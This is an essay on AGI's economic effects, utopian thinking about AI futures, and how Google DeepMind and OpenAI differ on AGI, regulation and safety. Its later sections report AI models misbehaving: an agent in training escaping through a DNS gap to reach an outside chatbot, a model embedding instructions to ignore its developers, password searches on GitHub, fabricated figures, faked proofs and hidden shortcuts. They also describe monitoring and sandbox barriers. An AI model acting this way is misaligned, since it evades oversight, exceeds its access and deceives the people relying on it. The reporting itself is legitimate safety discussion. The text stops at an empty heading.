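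Even if AI were better than people at everything, people could still have work because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. As long as computing power is scarce, it will make economic sense to use it for the most valuable tasks and leave the others to people.

### The case for a collapse in labour's share

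Comparative advantage guarantees work but not a decent wage. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than it costs to have AI do the same job equally well. If the computing for an hour's bookkeeping costs $30 and that price halves each year, the most a bookkeeper can earn falls to $3.75 an hour after three years. Surgeons and secretaries don't have this problem because the cost of training another surgeon doesn't halve each year.

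The argument about tasks also fails once AI can do the last one. While the tenth task still requires a person, automating the others makes that person more productive. Once AI can do the tenth as well, no person is needed to produce the report. AGI, as the directors define it, differs from a cash machine in being able to do that last task. This corresponds to RAND's "Agent World", in which agents do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. Even the number of bank tellers eventually fell, once customers could do most of their banking on a phone and had less need of a branch.

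Human workers might also be too hard to integrate into a machine economy to be worth employing, an idea Patel discussed with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell in a June 2026 interview. A team of agents that finishes a step every second would have to wait hours for a person to do one in the middle, and the delay could cost more than the person's work was worth.

In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) said that if labour loses its value in this way, the gains go mainly to the owners of capital. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works with the Anthropic Institute, spoke in a personal capacity.

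A lower share doesn't always mean lower pay. American workers receive roughly 60 per cent of national income. If AI makes the economy g times as large, their total pay falls only when their share drops below

60% ÷ g.

If the economy doubled in size and workers' share of income fell from 60 to 40 per cent, they would still earn a third more than before. At 30 per cent their income would be unchanged, and at 20 per cent it would be a third lower.

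Patel's guests discuss why the economy is then unlikely to shrink from a collapse in demand, which some people fear because workers without wages couldn't buy what the machines made. The usual reason is that the income still goes to somebody, and owners who don't spend it on goods can invest it in more data centres. This would keep the economy growing but wouldn't help anyone who had lost a job.

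### How to tell which is happening

Both groups can accept that the wider economy has changed little so far, but they expect different things next.

| Observation | Ordinary adjustment | Collapse of labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in exposed occupations | Dips, then recovers as the jobs change | Keeps falling towards the price of computing |
| People who lose their jobs | Find work at similar pay within a year or two | Take large pay cuts or stop looking |
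| Productivity and average pay | Rise together | Productivity rises and pay does not |
| New kinds of work | Companies hire people for it | Companies give it to agents from the start |

The last row is probably the most informative. New kinds of work restored employment in the past, but if agents can learn a new job as soon as it exists, history would no longer be a reliable guide. Signs of this would also appear early, in job advertisements and in the staffing of young companies. If Imas is right about wages, the unemployment rate would be among the last figures to change.

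Labour's share of income is the most direct measure, but it is slow and noisy. In American business it fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before language models, so a drop of one or two points would prove nothing. A fall of five points in three years, while productivity grew unusually fast, would be very hard to explain as ordinary adjustment. If productivity instead boomed for several years and pay kept pace, that would count against predictions of a collapse.

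### Countries with no AI companies

A negative income tax in the United States would not help a call-centre worker in Manila. Outsourcing employs well over a million people in the Philippines. If an American bank replaces some of these workers with an AI system, the Philippines loses their wages, and the profits go to another country, whose government taxes them.

The institute devotes a separate essay, *The case for global benefit from AI*, to the international question. Manyika told Curi that safety should be treated as an international matter because everybody will use the technology, and the same reasoning applies to its benefits.

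Cheap access could do a lot of good. A nurse in a village without a doctor could describe a rash and get competent advice in the local language. The model might be worth hundreds of dollars a year to her patients, even though serving one more user costs the company almost nothing. Mobile money is an encouraging precedent. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that Kenya's M-Pesa, which began in 2007 and lets people send money by text message, had lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty.

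More than two billion people still don't use the internet, and hundreds of millions have no electricity. Models also tend to work worst in languages with little written text, and the people who speak those languages often have the fewest doctors and teachers. A lower price for Gemini won't help these people until someone builds power lines or collects recordings of their languages, so any serious plan for access has to pay for such work.

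Anthropic's framework concentrates on the United States, though Anthropic intends the principles to apply globally. It accepts that the right policies for a country depend on its labour laws, its social contract and where the models are developed. Where the models are developed is the main difficulty for most countries, because a government cannot easily tax the profits of a company that has no office in its country.

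### Access or ownership

Constantin's article on the launch says the institute is asking about "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth". A stake could mean either the use of a model or a share of the profits.

The objection to a plan based on access is that customers don't own the models they depend on. A country whose hospitals all run on one foreign model has to accept that company's prices, its rules about what the model may say, and its decisions about when to retire old versions. The country's government may not be able to bargain, and the company may not be free to help. When the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, any foreign clinic that depended on them would have had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

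Supporters of access can reply that poor countries have gained enormously from vaccines, telephones and fertiliser that they did not invent or own. Ownership would also take decades to build, and a sick child needs advice now. This is a good argument for starting with access but a weaker one for forgoing ownership, because AGI could do the work that people in poor countries sell to foreigners, which telephones did not. Kenya had both access and part ownership. For years its government held 35 per cent of Safaricom, the company that runs M-Pesa, and collected dividends as Kenyans used the service.

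Governments could do something similar with AI by buying shares, much as Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies. The shares would tend to gain value if AI took over their countries' exports. But the countries most exposed to that loss have the least money to invest. To replace $5 billion a year of lost export income, a country would need a $125 billion fund paying out 4 per cent a year.

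Richer countries could instead give to poorer ones. *Why UBI won't save us from AI* comes from an October 2025 event hosted by Asterisk Magazine, the charity GiveDirectly and SwissNex, where practitioners and researchers compared cash transfers with "predistribution". Predistribution means giving people AI tools and capital before the gains arrive, rather than sharing out the income afterwards. Cash is better tested, since GiveDirectly and others have run large programmes for years, but the sums would have to be much bigger than anyone has promised. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year and gave away 1 per cent of it, the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would get about $12 each a year.

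Open models give countries some control over AI they don't own. A health ministry that has downloaded a model's weights can run it on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if US policy changes. The model would be some months behind the best, which is good enough for most clinics, but the ministry would still need to import the chips. Worries like Hassabis's about dangerous open models could lead to controls on publishing them, which would leave poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies, including Google, for access.

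## Pragmatic utopianism and its critics

People want money and access to AI for the sake of something else, and economists can't tell them what that should be. In his essay for the institute, Cave argues that if AGI is going to change society, people have to choose which changes they want, and he proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope.

Thomas More coined the word *utopia* in 1516, from Greek words meaning "no place", for an imaginary island. It now means a perfect society or, as a criticism, a plan that could never work. Cave starts with the trouble past utopias caused, then sets out principles for a better kind, and ends with an agenda. Nobody seems to have published a reply by early December 2026, so the objections to his idea come from people who wrote about utopias more generally, some of them long before AGI was a serious prospect.

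### What went wrong in the twentieth century

Utopias were once popular with reformers. Nikolay Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863), with its self-governing communes, inspired Russian anarchists, socialists and democrats, according to *Why utopias still matter* in Engelsberg Ideas. Two industrialised wars followed, and several governments tried to redesign whole societies. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, the famous books about the future were dystopias, such as *Brave New World* and *1984*.

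China's Great Leap Forward shows how a hopeful plan can be deadly. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes, hoping to overtake British industry in about fifteen years. Local officials were afraid to admit failure, so they reported enormous harvests. The state based its share of the grain on these false reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Plentiful food was a good goal, but so many people died because hardly anyone could safely tell the government that the plan was failing.

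### Why averting catastrophe is not enough

Cave's summary of his case is that "averting apocalypse is not enough: we need visions of utopia too." The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, supports the same conclusion with a simple model:

value of the future = S × F,

where S is the chance that civilisation survives and F is how good the future is if it does, as a share of the best that people could achieve. Suppose S is 90 per cent and F is 20 per cent, which gives 18 per cent. Removing every danger raises this to 20 per cent, while doubling F raises it to 36. But if S is 50 per cent and F is already 80, removing the danger doubles the value from 40 to 80 per cent, and perfecting the future raises it only to 50. The argument therefore works best for someone who expects humanity to survive and then make poor use of its chances.

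Early AI safety enthusiasts talked about colonising the universe, but their visions shrank as the technology came closer. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this was partly because some researchers thought extinction so likely that they worked only on preventing it, and partly because people in policy did not want to look weird. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explained why Anthropic had also said little about AI's benefits. He thought that market forces would bring many of them anyway, whereas the risks depended on what people did, and that a company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist.

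That is a sensible way for a laboratory to divide its time, but less convincing advice for a society. Markets will probably produce new drugs, but they are much less likely to settle how many hours people should work or what a town should do when its main employer no longer needs workers.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. If he is right, the public would benefit from other stories, but Google's website is an odd place to look for them because Google is part of that industry.

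### What humility and hope rule out

Cave says AGI should help to establish "the conditions for human flourishing". A government can provide conditions such as clean water, schools and free evenings without telling people how to spend those evenings. If "conditions" is read this way, his utopianism rules out an official way of life, even a pleasant one.

Humility is also a reason to avoid decisions that later generations cannot undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives examples such as delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. If a treaty lapses after ten years, people who know more than its drafters did can decide whether to renew it. But a government that expects the treaty to lapse may spend those ten years preparing to do what it prohibits. Humility does not always mean doing little, since Forethought also wants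 to prevent autocracy after AGI, and that could require forceful action early on.

Hassabis, one of the institute's directors, has been less cautious. He said in 2025 that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). A humble utopian could share his enthusiasm for space but would be unsure about the date and about whether the people of 2030 have any right to decide the matter.

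Hope rules out treating the future as settled. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, finds a similar idea in a new book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely, which he describes as "hope without guarantees". Optimism about technology can be passive by comparison. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines 14 texts linked to the leaders of the AI industry. Ten of them combine a nearly utopian future with the belief that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Fourteen selected texts can't show how common this view is, but the combination is awkward for Cave, because if technology will bring utopia by itself, nobody has to decide which transformations to want.

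### Deciding what to do with free time

If AI let a country produce a third more in each hour of work, a person who now works 40 hours a week could produce the same amount in 30. The historian Rutger Bregman has imagined a 15-hour week with a basic income, which *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes as increasingly possible. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week in about a century. Rich countries have become roughly as rich as he expected, but a full-time job still takes up most of the week. The extra wealth did not turn into free time by itself, which supports Cave's view that a society has to choose its goals.

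His principles rule out some of the options. Humility counts against a permanent limit of 30 hours for everyone, since some people love their work or need the money, and nobody knows how a whole country would use the time. Leaving the matter to employers and seeing what happens conflicts with the principle of hope. A middle option would be something like a right to shorter hours, with a review after five years. Since 2000 most Dutch employees have been able to ask for fewer hours, and their employers need a serious business reason to refuse.

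A trial would also fit pragmatic utopianism. In Britain in 2022, 61 organisations tried a four-day week without cutting pay, and 56 chose to continue after six months. But these employers had volunteered, so the result is weak evidence of how a four-day week would work in a hospital already short of nurses.

An individual right may not be enough, though. Two young lawyers who both want to go home at five might stay until nine because they know the partners will promote whoever stays later. A common limit on hours would give both what they want, but it would also bind a colleague who enjoys the long evenings, and appealing to humility doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

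It is also unclear whether the country should take the gain as free time. It could keep the 40-hour week, tax the extra output, and pay for better care of old people. Both free evenings and good care are conditions for flourishing. Cave's principles rule out drift and permanent blueprints, and they favour trials, but they do not settle the hardest part of the decision, which is choosing between free time and better care.

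### How far Popper would agree

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper contrasted *utopian engineering*, which starts from a blueprint for the whole of society, with *piecemeal engineering*, in which reformers tackle the worst evils one at a time and watch the results.

Popper's argument is partly about knowledge: a government that changes farming, schools and family life all at once cannot tell which change caused a famine that follows. It is also about power, because rebuilding a society takes decades of central control, and rulers who cannot risk stopping will tend to silence complaints, including those from which they could have learned what was wrong. The Great Leap Forward, which began thirteen years after the book appeared, fits this description closely. Finally, Popper saw no scientific way of choosing ultimate goals. People who disagree about them can still compromise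 on particular reforms, but a blueprint that works only as a whole leaves them much less room to do so.

Cave's humility answers most of this criticism if it means having no blueprint and changing course when something fails. Popper also allowed for more ambitious reform than the word "piecemeal" suggests. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he accepted that a constitutional reform could be piecemeal, and that a series of reforms could follow one general aim, such as making incomes more equal. A pragmatic utopian who pursues more free time through trials that can fail is doing much the same.

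Cave is close to Popper on method but disagrees with him about goals. Popper wanted governments to reduce suffering and mostly leave the pursuit of happiness to private life, partly because people agree more easily on what is terrible than on what is ideal. Many positive goals can be reworded to fit this approach. A lack of free time, for example, can be called overwork. A year off for every citizen at the age of 40 would be lovely, but it is hard to describe as the cure for an urgent evil. Cave wants politics to have an attractive future to aim for as well as problems to fix.

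AGI may be a bigger problem for Popper's case for piecemeal reform than Cave's argument is. Piecemeal reform works only if the rest of society stays the same long enough for people to see what the reform did. If Hassabis is right that AI will bring change ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy could change so much during a five-year trial of shorter hours that the results would no longer apply. Someone who accepts Popper's argument would then have a reason to want slower AI development.

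The other possibility is to learn faster. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes testing new institutions on simulated people, using citizens' assemblies and democratically run firms as examples. A failed simulation harms nobody, and reformers can rerun it many times. But the behavior of simulated people depends on their designers' data and assumptions, and the data come from societies in which most adults need a job. Simulations are therefore better at showing that a plan fails even on its own assumptions than at showing that an unfamiliar way of life will succeed.

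### Berlin and the conflict of values

Isaiah Berlin's objection would apply even if a simulation were perfect. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that ultimate values conflict. More liberty can mean less equality, and mercy can require giving up some justice. Berlin saw no common scale for weighing these values, so he thought a perfect society, in which people realise every good thing fully, was impossible even in principle.

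A superintelligence might remove much of the ignorance that worried Popper. It could perhaps work out exactly how much less care old people would get under a 30-hour week, but the country would still have to decide whether to accept that loss. Berlin's argument is also a problem for MacAskill's F, which needs a single scale running up to the best possible future.

Cave could reply that abundance eases many of these conflicts. With a third more output, a country can have somewhat shorter hours and somewhat better care. This is a good reply where the conflict comes from a shortage of money or labour, but it fails where the goods themselves exclude each other. For example, parents, however rich they are, cannot protect a teenager from every mistake and also let her learn from her own.

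Berlin's practical advice was to make trade-offs and keep people out of desperate situations. A humble utopian can accept this by pursuing several goals and settling for less than the maximum of each. The result would be a decent compromise, and some people might wonder why Cave wants to call it utopia.

### Kelly's protopia

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has a different name for a better future, *protopia*, which he coined in 2011 and made his full case for in July 2026. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) describes a world that gets perhaps 1 or 2 per cent better each year. Hardly anyone notices such a small improvement at the time, but it compounds. At 1 per cent a year, things become twice as good in 70 years and about 20 times as good in 300.

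Kelly expects new technologies to keep causing problems, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity. He expects AI to cause the greatest problems yet because he considers it the most powerful invention so far. For him, progress means having slightly more choices after each round of problems and solutions. Three hundred years ago most people could only be farmers or farmers' wives, but their descendants can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

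He rejects utopia even as a guiding ideal, because it hides that every benefit has a drawback. He also thinks that a world without problems would be boring, and that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". These are good objections to a finished, problem-free society, but they are weaker against Cave, who wants humility about plans and doesn't need to promise that problems will end.

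Protopia also gives people little help in choosing a direction. Kelly's rule is to increase options, but one person's options can conflict with another's. Software that lets a shop call in staff at an hour's notice gives the manager more options but leaves the staff unable to plan their week. Somebody has to decide whose options count, which brings back the question of goals.

A disaster that destroyed half of what people had built would cancel 70 years of progress at 1 per cent a year. If AI makes such disasters more likely, people have to protect steady improvement, and Kelly's own rule about avoiding choices that reduce options would justify some large and sudden precautions.

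### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom made his name with a book about how superintelligence could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines that it goes well and asks what people would do all day in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can.

Losing paid work is only the shallow version of the problem, because people could still cook, exercise and bring up their children. In the deeper version, a pill keeps them fit without exercise and a machine is a better parent, so even unpaid effort achieves nothing they couldn't get without it. Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities people value for themselves. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use a club to get the ball into the hole. And some purposes depend on who carries them out, so a widow who has promised to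 visit her husband's grave cannot send a robot instead.

Bostrom told The Independent that he wants people to understand "how big the future could be", and that at some point they will have to deliberate about where to steer the world. He agrees with Cave about that. But he suggests in his book that flourishing may require some difficulty, in which case removing every hardship would be a mistake.

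Unemployed people tend to be less happy than their loss of income alone would explain. Using German data, Clemens Hetschko and two colleagues found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their days hardly changed. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from failing to do what other people expect, and that part might shrink if hardly anyone had a job. But retirees live in a society that still needs other people's work, so their experience cannot show how people would feel if no one's work were needed.

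### Who chooses the goals?

Cave writes that "we" must decide, which could mean the citizens of one country, everyone whom AGI affects, or the few thousand people who build it. Since 2017, Google DeepMind has employed Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on this problem. Baird profiled him for the Guardian in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (2026). In a 2020 paper, Gabriel argued that the hard part of giving AI values is settling who picks them. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese account of his work, *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), nobody should impose a single system of values on a plural society, because reasonable people in it disagree. Gabriel's team has since proposed that developers weigh the interests of the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Developers and users can speak for themselves, but it is much less clear who would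 represent society.

An essay on a company's website can affect a democratic choice without forcing anyone to agree with it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses Sheila Jasanoff's term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for shared visions of the future that shape what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. It builds on earlier research, including Cave's own work on stories about AI.

A small voting example shows how much power setting the agenda can give. Suppose a country has to choose one use for the gains from AI, and three groups of equal size rank the options differently.

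| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | Shorter hours | Higher pay | Public care |
| Young families | Higher pay | Public care | Shorter hours |
| Older people | Public care | Shorter hours | Higher pay |

Of three groups, two prefer shorter hours to higher pay, two prefer higher pay to public care, and two prefer public care to shorter hours. If the country votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the option left for the second vote always wins. So whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome, even though every vote is free and fair.

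The institute has no such power over any parliament, and one philosopher's essay will not decide what a country does with its working week. Google's products and spending matter far more. According to 虎嗅网, four technology companies planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The same article reports that Google has agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. The ban was a considered decision about how people should use AI, but it lasted only as long as Google supported it.

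For this reason, some critics would address power before visions of the future. Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, calls democratic control "the central political question" and wants movements strong enough to take the technology from "corporate monarchs". Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Expert Comment* (2026) that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more in return than promises of growth. Cave could help them say what else to demand, but they would still need a way to make companies deliver it. Even Amodei, who runs one of these companies, wrote that it was dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world".

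In Cave's defence, proposing a goal is different from imposing one. He is a Cambridge academic, and his call for humility hardly justifies letting any one company choose the goal. If philosophers kept quiet, the public would hear about the future mainly from executives with products to sell.

Ireland has shown one way to stop any interested party from controlling the agenda. Its Citizens' Assembly, made up of an appointed chair and 99 people chosen to reflect the population, spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence about abortion. It recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed. A similar assembly could consider working time, hear from Cave, trade unions and employers, and decide which options to put to the public. Google could give evidence on the same terms as everyone else. But an Irish assembly's recommendations can take effect only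 in Ireland, and only if its politicians and voters agree. The call-centre worker in Manila has no vote in the countries where the companies developing AGI are based.

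## How Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ on AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its executives said this could be the moment when AI equalled human capabilities, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Less than two weeks later, Google DeepMind's Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

### What the press compared

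Constantin's report on the institute's launch contrasts Legg's view with that of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and does not speak for OpenAI. But Huang was talking about an OpenAI product. He declared that AGI had arrived after OpenAI unveiled Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

OpenAI was vaguer. Its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is stronger than the words Siegler quotes.

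Сизов draws a different contrast, linking Shah and Dragan's essay to the alarm over Astra's reasoning technique. OpenAI's own statements don't show a difference of belief on this point. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything Astra does, including its chain of thought. The companies may differ in how much readability they would give up for performance, but OpenAI has not published Astra's design, and Google has its own hard case in DiffusionGemma. Curi's article on the launch does not compare the companies.

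The table sets out their positions. The people named in it do not always speak for their employers.

| Question | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is AGI? | A system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Has it arrived? | No (Legg) | Arguably (Brockman) |
| If not, when? | In two to three years (Hassabis, October) | Inside the company by the end of 2026 (executives, about September) |
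| How should society prepare? | Debate widely, and make tests compulsory once they work | Pass national rules now and improve them later |
| Which outside checks? | A US standards body, voluntary at first | Independent assessments under federal law, and shared limits on capability |

### One machine, two definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet this definition if it could work for weeks without supervision and was better than nearly all accountants, programmers, lawyers and call-centre staff at their jobs, even if it could not learn a new card game by watching a few hands, as most ten-year-olds can.

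Quill could be AGI under OpenAI's charter, because very few jobs require learning card games, but it is not AGI under the launch essay's definition. It would not even be Legg's "minimal AGI", since most people can learn card games and Quill can't.

Conversely, a system could have every cognitive ability of an average adult without being better at any of them. It would meet the launch essay's definition of AGI if the standard is an ordinary brain, but not OpenAI's, which requires a system to outperform people.

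Even Quill's status depends on how one measures work. Suppose that desk jobs make up 60 per cent of all paid hours and 70 per cent of all wages, and that Quill outperforms people at 80 per cent of desk work but can do no manual work. It then covers 48 per cent of work measured by hours and 56 per cent measured by wages, and the charter does not specify which measure determines "most" work.

OpenAI's definition gives economic policymakers a more useful warning. A government would need Jacobs and Imas's policies as soon as Quill went on sale, regardless of what it could do with cards. Neither definition would give much warning of a cyberattack, because a system could be very good at breaking into networks without being able to do most jobs.

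Both companies seem to recognise this, because their safety rules depend on particular dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity, and tightened its monitoring. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise uses "critical capability levels".

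The term "AGI" once had financial consequences for OpenAI because its contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to AGI's arrival. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Brockman told reporters that AGI no longer triggers any contract terms. OpenAI can now announce an "AGI era" without much legal risk, so the announcement is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived than it would once have been.

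### Does OpenAI believe AGI is here?

OpenAI's leaders made several different statements about AGI within about three weeks. At the end of August, the company expected to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that Sam Altman would call AGI, according to PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*. Days before the Astra launch, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the blogger Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. Three days after the launch, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that executives thought they were 80 per cent of the way to AGI. Brockman then told the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the AGI era, IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼* (2026) reported on 15 September.

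These statements are consistent only if an "AGI era" can begin before AGI does. OpenAI's more formal writing is also cautious. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, does not use the term AGI in the essay he published six days after the launch. He writes that agents can do *some* tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Those abilities are impressive but fall far short of outperforming people at most paid work, so on this evidence Astra doesn't clearly meet the charter's definition. Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

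The institute's directors think AGI is near but that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, an article on the French site Developpez. Brockman could probably accept that Astra has these limits. If so, he and Legg disagree mainly about whether to call it AGI. If both men were given the same list of tasks and agreed on which ones Astra can do reliably, that would show that their dispute is about the word.

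### Laws now or tests first

They disagree more substantially about legislation. Hassabis would rather have no regulation than bad regulation passed in a hurry. Lehane asks for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and thinks "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting for the most advanced labs before it adjourned.

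Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws. Lehane endorsed four California bills covering independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots for children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He hopes similar laws in enough states will become a national standard that Congress can copy, which he calls "reverse federalism".

Hassabis and Lehane disagree partly over which mistake is easier to correct. Congress rarely repairs a bad law quickly, so a poor test written into law could delay safe models for years, as Hassabis fears. But if he is right that AGI is two to three years away, there may be time for only one round of legislation before it arrives. A timeline that short strengthens Lehane's case. The two also disagree less than their language suggests, since Hassabis wants his tests to become compulsory eventually.

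OpenAI's position is quite new. In 2024 both companies objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now supports, and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The best evidence of a real change would be OpenAI's support for a law that goes against its own interests and that Congress is about to pass.

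*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman that goes further than Hassabis's plan in one respect, by setting common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Unlike Hassabis's release tests, these limits would also cover models that a company keeps for itself.

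Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit lies or how a lab would pass the check. They suggest measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Labs would have to use the same test text, and the figure would not measure what a model gains from better tools or from working in a team.

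### How each company decides that a model is ready

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before each move. The company set out this policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes it in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then depends much more on the model behaving well. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results in a "system card" and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

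OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, adds that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has written safety documentation. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. For example, the claim might be that a training run cannot reach the internet, and the argument would be that two separate barriers block it. The evidence would include attempts by the company's best models to break through each barrier. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

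Eight days earlier, an OpenAI agent in training had found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff would pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

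Google DeepMind adopted safety cases earlier than OpenAI. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level, and before some large internal deployments. OpenAI's guidelines would apply sooner, during training. At both companies, the people who judge the case work for the company that wants to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

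Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have similar outside checks before release. Both take part in the US government's voluntary testing scheme, and both signed the White House accord in September. Constantin notes that the US review of Astra was voluntary and was not official clearance.

Neither company has always published safety results on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a delay that some British parliamentarians later condemned as a broken promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

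OpenAI has also been more explicit about how it wants its models to behave. It publishes these intentions in its Model Spec, so outsiders can check a model's behavior against them. Gabriel's work at Google DeepMind on whose interests an AI should weigh covers similar ground, but it is research, so customers can't hold Gemini to it.

### What each company discloses

On 16 September, as Google DeepMind opened its institute, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models misbehaving, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An unreleased Astra-family model had put instructions to ignore its developers into 27 of the summaries it wrote for its own later use. Another model searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for leaked passwords. When it still could not get the company earnings figures it was looking for, it made them up.

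OpenAI also set itself deadlines. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, have no fixed limit. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure. The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) describes the deadlines as the first from any lab and suggests they could pressure Google and Anthropic to follow.

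The deadlines are a real improvement, since the oldest of the six cases dated from October, about eleven months earlier. But OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and the most serious cases are likely to go on the slow one.

California law already requires large developers, including both companies, to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its practices fit that law and European rules. The state keeps individual reports confidential, so OpenAI's policy goes further than the law requires by making cases public, including some that would not count as critical.

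Google has usually disclosed its failures in research papers and model reports. A paper described the agents that faked proofs, and the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon described the penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts. These accounts explain the causes of a failure better than a short notice can, but outsiders don't get them until the research or the model is ready.

OpenAI's longer list of incidents doesn't prove that its models are worse. OpenAI may be searching more thoroughly, since its monitoring now uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Google could have fewer incidents, detect fewer or publish fewer. Having the same outside evaluators search both companies' records with the same methods would help to distinguish between these explanations.

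### Each company's best account of itself

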